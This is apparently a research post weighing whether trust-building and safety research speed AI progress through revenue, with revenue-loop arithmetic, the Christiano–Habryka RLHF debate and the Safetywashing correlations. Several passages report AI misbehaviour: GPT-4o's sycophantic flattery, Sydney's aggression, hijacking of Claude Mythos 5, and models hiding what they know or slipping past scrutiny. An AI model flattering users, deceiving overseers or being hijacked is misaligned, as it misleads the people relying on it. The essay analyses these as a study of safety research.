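In the core loop, AI helps improve its own algorithms. The economic loops pass through revenue, and all of them are proportional to one elasticity, the percentage by which revenue rises when capability rises by 1%. If customers spent no more as AI improved, these loops would vanish.

Their estimates roughly illustrate why customers' trust could make a large difference when the loops' total strength is near 1, the threshold for sustaining acceleration. Without the economic loops, each point on Epoch's index would have to raise research productivity by 15% to sustain acceleration. They put the actual figure at about 9%, so the core loop has a strength of about 0.6. Suppose the economic loops added 0.5, for a total of 1.1. If distrust halved revenue's response to capability, the total would drop to 0.85, and progress would no longer sustain its own acceleration.

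The 0.5 is invented, since Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calculation, partly because they expect those loops to be slower. The 9% is probably too high, because it relies on Anthropic staff's own estimate that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues do expect, though, that if progress keeps depending on more compute, even minor obstacles to deployment will slow the growth of both revenue and compute.

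Steady distrust wouldn't change the elasticity. If a developer always loses 20% of its potential sales, its revenue still rises by the same percentage with each improvement as it would without the loss. Distrust changes the condition only if it grows or shrinks as AI gets better.

### Three ways to add a trust gate

A *trust gate* is any part of a model that keeps customers from fully using and paying for what AI can already do. Modellers could represent it as a delay, a higher capability requirement or a share of value that developers fail to collect, and each would change the path of AI progress differently.

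In the earlier bank example, a delay lowered spending on AI but not how fast that spending grew. When revenue pays for the next model, a delay also slows growth. Suppose a developer spends its revenue on compute, trains a better model and sells it, and each round takes 12 months and quadruples its compute. If customers test every new model for an extra month before buying, a round takes 13 months and compute grows only 3.6-fold a year. After five years the developer has about 40% less compute than it would have had without the delay. Much of this effect would disappear if investors paid for compute in advance.

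A higher capability requirement fits the evidence on reliability better, since METR's 80% time horizons are much shorter than its 50% horizons. Suppose customers rely on AI for a task only once compute, adjusted for better algorithms, reaches ten times the amount needed to do the task at all. In the GATE example, 18% of all tasks would then be ones that AI could do but people didn't yet let it do. If chips increase compute fourfold each year and better algorithms add a threefold gain, adjusted compute grows twelvefold a year, and customers start using AI for each task about 11 months after it can first do it. Unlike a fixed delay, this lag shrinks if progress speeds up. But GATE ranks tasks only by complexity, so it would treat an email the same as a payment that is just as easy for AI but far more expensive to get wrong.

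The uncollected share accounts for customers who use AI but pay the developer less because they spend part of its value on checking and insurance. If the share stays constant, revenue is lower but grows at the same rate. If the share instead rises from 20% to 60% over four years because AI takes on riskier work, revenue ends up at half what it would have been with a constant share. Revenue that would have grown fourfold a year grows about 3.4-fold.

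### What extra revenue is worth in days

Suppose revenue jumps once, to R times what it would have been, and then keeps growing at its old rate. If compute grows G-fold a year and e is the pass-through from revenue to compute, each level of compute arrives earlier by

e × ln R/ln G years

With fourfold growth and full pass-through, 20% more revenue brings each level forward by 48 days. With a pass-through of 0.5, in the middle of the long-run range estimated above for the industry's amount of compute, the gain is 24 days.

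The reinvestment loop adds to this. If 1% more compute yields b% more revenue, each round of extra compute leads to another that is eb times as large, so the total is 1/(1 − eb) times the first round. With e and b both at 0.5, the 24 days become 32.

| One-off rise in revenue | Full pass-through, no feedback | Pass-through 0.5, no feedback | Pass-through 0.5, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48 days | 24 days | 32 days |
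| 50% | 107 days | 53 days | 71 days |
| 100% | 183 days | 91 days | 122 days |

The last row gives an upper limit. If distrust currently costs developers half of their potential revenue, eliminating that distrust would double revenue once. Even with full pass-through, that would be a gain of six months, before counting feedback.

The value of b is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates imply that ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points on Epoch's index, and the AI Futures forecasters associate 15 points with ten times as much revenue. Together these figures suggest b is about 1, which would raise the 24 days to 48. With full pass-through as well, the sum would be infinite, so the revenue loop could sustain itself. But revenue has also grown because customers learned what AI was good for and developers built better products around it, so b is probably below 1.

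Feedback also takes time. Large purchases of AI chips usually take about half a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, and the developer then has to train and sell a model before the next round begins. In the 32-day example, the first round supplies 24 days, the second 6 and the third 1.5, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the later rounds.

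Higher revenue brings better AI forward by less than it brings compute forward, because algorithms account for part of the progress. If algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of revenue, compute arrives 24 days earlier but capability arrives only about 13 days earlier. Revenue would matter more if compute grew more slowly. At twofold growth a year, the same 20% rise with a pass-through of 0.5 would bring each level of compute forward by 48 days instead of 24.

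A lasting change in growth is different because its effect accumulates. If greater trust let compute grow 4.2-fold a year instead of fourfold, the industry would gain about 13 days every year, putting it about 64 days ahead after five years and 128 after ten. But customers catching up with what AI can do would raise growth only until they had caught up. For growth to stay higher, trust would have to keep removing losses that would otherwise have grown, as in the example where the uncollected share rose to 60%.

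### Can developers do without outside customers?

Davidson expects that delays in moving workers to new tasks will slow the wider economy more than they slow AI research. AI might take over a truck driver's whole job but only parts of an AI researcher's, so the researcher can spend more time on the rest. He also believes extra thinking speeds up research much more than it speeds up the supply of ordinary goods and services, which depends more on physical infrastructure.

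The same reasoning applies to distrust, because developers can use their own models without outside buyers. If the speed of takeoff depends mostly on AI research, as Davidson believes, customers' caution could have almost no effect on AI progress.

Developers seem to adopt their own models quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues' model allows AI to get rapidly better at improving algorithms while the wider economy barely changes.

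However, developers have to check AI's work too. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will help most with work that is easy to check, such as making models less expensive to run, and less with designing new architectures. One of the AI Futures forecasters thinks that weaknesses in "epistemics and alignment", roughly whether AI reasons soundly and does what people intend, could become the main obstacle to building an Automated Coder. He believes they have already reduced the speedup from AI. If he is right, more reliable models would accelerate AI research directly, even if they brought in no extra sales.

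Research also needs compute, which outsiders pay for. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. So a developer can use AI in its own research even if its customers are cautious about using AI, but it still depends on their money to pay for compute.

It depends more on that money if AI researchers cannot make up for a shortage of experiments. Suppose AI multiplies research labour tenfold, compute for experiments stays the same, and the two have equal weight. If clever planning can replace many experiments, so that research effort is the square root of labour times compute, effort rises 3.2-fold, and doubling the compute would add 41%. If ideas are nearly useless without experiments, as with the ρ of −1 in the earlier example, effort rises only 1.8-fold, and doubling the compute would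 add 83%.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues cite only one attempt to measure this, which they describe as inconclusive. GATE can't settle the question because it makes progress in algorithms depend on research spending, with no separate role for a developer's own AI systems.

Revenue also matters more in a longer takeoff. If AI research sped up enough to transform the field within a year, a developer with cash reserves like Anthropic's could keep operating despite weak sales. If the takeoff lasted three years, as Davidson predicted, the developer would probably have to raise more money from investors, who would want to know whether customers were buying.

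## Does research on reliability and honesty speed up AI progress?

Extra revenue brings better AI forward by weeks at most in the examples above. Research on reliability and honesty can take credit only for the part that wouldn't have happened without it. AI researchers have argued about this mostly over one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In outline, it works like this:

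1. A language model writes several answers to the same request.
2. People say which answer they prefer.
3. A second model learns to predict their preferences.
4. Developers train the first model to write answers that the second one rates highly.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 as part of *alignment* research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He was more interested in how people can supervise AI when they can't easily judge its work, but he thought researchers would struggle to make progress on that harder problem until somebody had built the simple version. Colleagues later used RLHF in OpenAI's products. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with it, and the chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release in November 2022.

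### Did RLHF speed up AI?

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF. He argued that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. He also argued that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested in a greater rush. He expects safety research in general to add little to AI's abilities, since few people do it and they aren't trying to speed AI up.

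He guessed that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020 and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano posted this, disagreed in the comments. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. He also doubted that others would soon have used the method. Apart from Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, he knew of no leading developer that had set up its own RLHF training before ChatGPT.

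The two disagreed less once they estimated the size of the effect. Habryka estimated that total investment in AI was $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion would add 2–5%. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at building powerful AI. If RLHF accounts for half of that effect, his estimate for the method is four to eight weeks.

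Their remaining disagreement was mostly about what would have happened without RLHF. Christiano thought that a chatbot trained on good example conversations would have done about as well, and that ChatGPT became popular because anyone could easily talk to it. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023. Microsoft had reportedly trained it without RLHF. One commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since older models trained without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as Sydney did.

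Someone also suggested in the discussion that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones, and that companies base launch decisions largely on how well a product avoids bad answers. This is probably the best argument that reliability research has a large commercial effect. But if the reports about its training are right, Microsoft launched its Sydney chatbot without RLHF.

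One critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either achieved nothing, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding AI up. Christiano replied that most research mainly makes things happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

### How reliability research could raise revenue

Suppose the shipping firm's AI system still gets 95% of customs forms right but learns to flag the ones it is unsure about. Out of 100 forms, it flags ten, including four of the five wrong ones. An employee fills in those ten by hand, and the other 90 go out unchecked. The firm's gain per form rises to $12, compared with $8.50 if an employee checks every form.

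The developer still gets about $1 per form, so it earns more only if it raises its price or the firm finds more work for the system. Reliability research should therefore raise revenue most when it makes additional tasks worth automating, such as paying invoices without approval.

Investors and lenders may also put up more money if they expect fewer disasters. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that problems discovered after a model's release could force it to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Research that finds such problems before release would make withdrawal or retraining less likely, but any effect on Anthropic's borrowing costs is a guess.

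### Would developers do the research anyway?

Since developers have a commercial reason to fix errors themselves, outside researchers can often take credit only for finding a fix sooner.

Suppose a fix raises revenue by 20%, developers buy 20% more chips as a result, and they would otherwise have found the fix six months later. If their compute grows fourfold a year, half the chips they own at the end of those six months are ones they bought during them. They therefore have 10% more compute than they would otherwise have had, which puts them 25 days ahead. A year later, the extra chips add only 2.5% to a much larger stock, and the lead is under a week. After two years, it is less than two days. (Discoveries that developers made with the extra compute could last longer.)

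Commercial pressure doesn't fix every problem, though. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its launch process had no specific test for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, though its researchers had been studying related problems. The company used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, not to block a launch. Outside research on problems like sycophancy is probably harder to replace than research on errors that customers already complain about.

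### Which safety measures improve with capability?

Some safety problems shrink as models become more capable, even if nobody works on them specifically. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to find out which ones. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then checked whether models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on safety tests.

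A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings match exactly, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe on that measure. Two ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so a safety test with a higher correlation measures little besides capability.

| Safety measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
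| Giving answers that people like (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Resisting tricks that make a model break its rules | −28% to −43% |
| Resisting sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −81% to −88% |

About half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues studied mostly tracked capability. They warn that this allows "safetywashing", in which a developer presents an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. They advise safety researchers to focus on problems that will persist as models grow.

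For calibration, the result depended on the measure. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20%. If a model always states confidence c and is right a share p of the time, its Brier score is in effect

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

and lower is better. The first term measures calibration, but the second falls as a model approaches perfect accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and says so scores 0.24. One that is right 95% of the time but claims only 80% confidence scores 0.07. The second model wins easily despite its worse calibration.

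The correlations don't show what caused the improvements. Developers may train their best models more carefully, so dedicated work could explain some of the apparent effect of capability. The models are also old, with Llama 3 among the strongest. Later evidence only partly fits the pattern. Rabanser's team found that newer agents were better calibrated, which suggests calibration may now improve more readily with general progress. But attackers hijacked Claude Mythos 5 far more often than the less capable Sonnet 5, so capability alone doesn't make models secure.

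If this pattern holds, research on factual accuracy mostly brings forward gains that would have come anyway. Research on hijacking is harder to replace, and businesses would pay for the results, so it could speed up AI progress more. Research on sycophancy is also hard to replace, but it could raise or lower sales.

### Can honesty cost sales?

In the earlier test example, a model knew 60 of 100 answers and could either decline the rest or guess. A casual user who doesn't check would see 60 answers from an honest chatbot and 100 from a guesser, and might prefer the guesser. The shipping firm would prefer the honest chatbot, because the firm finds out about wrong answers when it is fined for them. Honesty research should therefore help sales to businesses more than sales to casual users.

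The GPT-4o episode shows how a developer can unintentionally reward flattery. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Before launch, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because of the users' response.

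OpenAI finished launching the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. Users had complained that the model was too obsequious, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People may enjoy flattery in a short trial and tire of it later.

This is evidence that users' first reactions can favour a less honest model, but not that dishonesty earns more money over time. The update was available too briefly to show whether it would have led people to cancel their subscriptions. Milder flattery might also have gone unnoticed and kept some users coming back. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when users like the model.

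### A safeguard that customers disliked

A safeguard can also put buyers off without changing a model's answers. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the models' answers, for 30 days to look for misuse, such as new kinds of cyberattack. Some business customers had contracts under which Anthropic kept none of this data. They could keep using older models on those terms, but they had to accept the new rule to use Fable.

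Many businesses declined to accept Anthropic's data retention policy for Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, wouldn't run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have stored the questions. In a report quoted by Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic acknowledged that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". It later listed the policy among the risks to its business, and thezvi notes that the prospectus discusses Fable's retention problem. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that in August, OpenAI announced an option to keep no customer data.

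In September, Anthropic said it would replace the rule. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic had spent hundreds of hours working with customers on an alternative, which it began introducing in November. Customers still have to keep the data for 30 days, but can store it in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the data for signs of an attack. If it finds any, both Anthropic and the customer get an alert, but only the customer can read the conversation.

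The policy clearly put some customers off, but its cost in revenue is uncertain because it was only one of several possible causes of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. In June, American export restrictions also forced the company to temporarily disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), and some customers may have left for that reason instead.

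The replacement shows that technical work can reduce the sales lost because of a safeguard. It may also weaken the safeguard. For instance, if the attacker works for the customer, the people who receive the alert may not want to investigate.

### New sales or a rival's sales?

Suppose the retention rule cost Anthropic 5% of what it would otherwise have sold in the third quarter, or about $900 million. If customers spent four-fifths of that money with OpenAI and other rivals, the AI industry lost only about $180 million.

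When a model becomes more trustworthy, its developer may win customers from competitors without increasing the industry's total revenue. For example, a bank might switch from GPT to Claude because Claude is harder to hijack. That switch would affect AI progress only if Anthropic used the bank's money differently than OpenAI would have.

But rivals also respond to each other. Anthropic had more reason to replace its retention rule once OpenAI offered better terms, and customers of both companies now have an option that suits them. Published research can help every developer, so it should enlarge the market more than one company's secret method does. The market grows when a bank that trusted no agent with payments finds one safe enough to buy, but not when a bank just switches to a safer supplier.

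Developers' own use of AI doesn't depend on customers' trust, which is another reason to expect a small effect. More reliable models could still speed up AI research directly, but the estimate below doesn't include this.

### How many days could it add up to?

With full pass-through and compute growing fourfold a year, 20% more revenue brings each level of compute forward by 48 days. Suppose that a quarter of this gain comes from dedicated research that nobody would otherwise have done. The research then speeds up compute growth by

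s × e × 365 × ln R/ln G = 12 days

where s is that quarter, e is the pass-through, R is 1.2 and G is 4. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range | Days gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra industry revenue | 20% | 5% to 50% | 3 to 27 |
| Share due to research nobody else would have done | 25% | 5% to 50% | 2 to 24 |
| Pass-through | 1 | 0.3 to 1 | 4 to 12 |
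| Yearly growth of compute | Fourfold | Fivefold to twofold | 10 to 24 |

The amount of extra revenue and the share due to dedicated research matter most and are the hardest to measure. If either is zero, there is no gain. The amount is lower if the market-share objection is right, and the share is lower if developers would do the work anyway.

Full pass-through is a high estimate for the whole industry. If pass-through is 0.5, the 12 days become 6. Better algorithms also account for part of AI progress, so if algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of revenue, AI's abilities arrive only about 3 days earlier.

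Combining the low ends of the first three ranges gives less than five hours of extra compute growth, and combining the high ends gives 53 days. These figures would be higher if they accounted for feedback from the reinvestment loop, and lower if they accounted for fixes that developers would soon have found themselves.

The 12 days cover all such research. A charity that pays for a hundredth of it would be responsible for about three hours.

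### Is the safety worth the lost time?

People who worry that AI is advancing too fast are concerned that speeding it up leaves less time to prepare. Suppose an extra year of preparation would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and every day counts equally. Losing 12 days would then raise the chance by about 0.03 percentage points. If the research lowers the chance by more than that, it makes the world safer overall.

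Research that mainly raises sales could easily fail this test. Making an AI system fill in customs forms more consistently probably does almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe, although it saves a shipping firm some fines. People who think faster AI progress would do more good than harm would count the extra speed as a benefit.

By contrast, a method for detecting when a model is hiding what it knows may bring in few customers but could prevent a lot of harm. Christiano is particularly interested in this kind of work, and in creating small examples of dangerous behaviour to study. He doesn't think research on RLHF is automatically good for safety, and wants researchers to explain which important failure their work addresses.

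Some research has both effects. An agent that resists hijacking is easier to sell and harder for criminals to use. If the 12 days came entirely from such work, that work would need to prevent only a small share of catastrophes to be worthwhile, based on the figures above.

Safety research can also affect progress without changing sales. Anthropic delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026). Research could shorten such delays by improving safeguards, or cause them by improving tests. A one-month delay would change that developer's schedule by more than the 12 days.

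How much a lost week matters also changes over time. Christiano thought that bringing a breakthrough like ChatGPT forward by a week did little harm, because few people were working to reduce AI risks in 2018. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous, so on his view losing a week then would be much worse.

Critics of RLHF also worry that it makes models look safe without removing the underlying problem. Christiano replies that researchers can still study models trained without it, and that companies would otherwise hide the same problems with cruder fixes. Still, reliability can reduce scrutiny. If an agent makes an obvious mistake every day, somebody will keep reading its work, but if it makes one a year, they will probably stop, and may then miss a rare dangerous action. Research that makes ordinary errors rarer is therefore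 safer when other research provides a way to catch dangerous actions.
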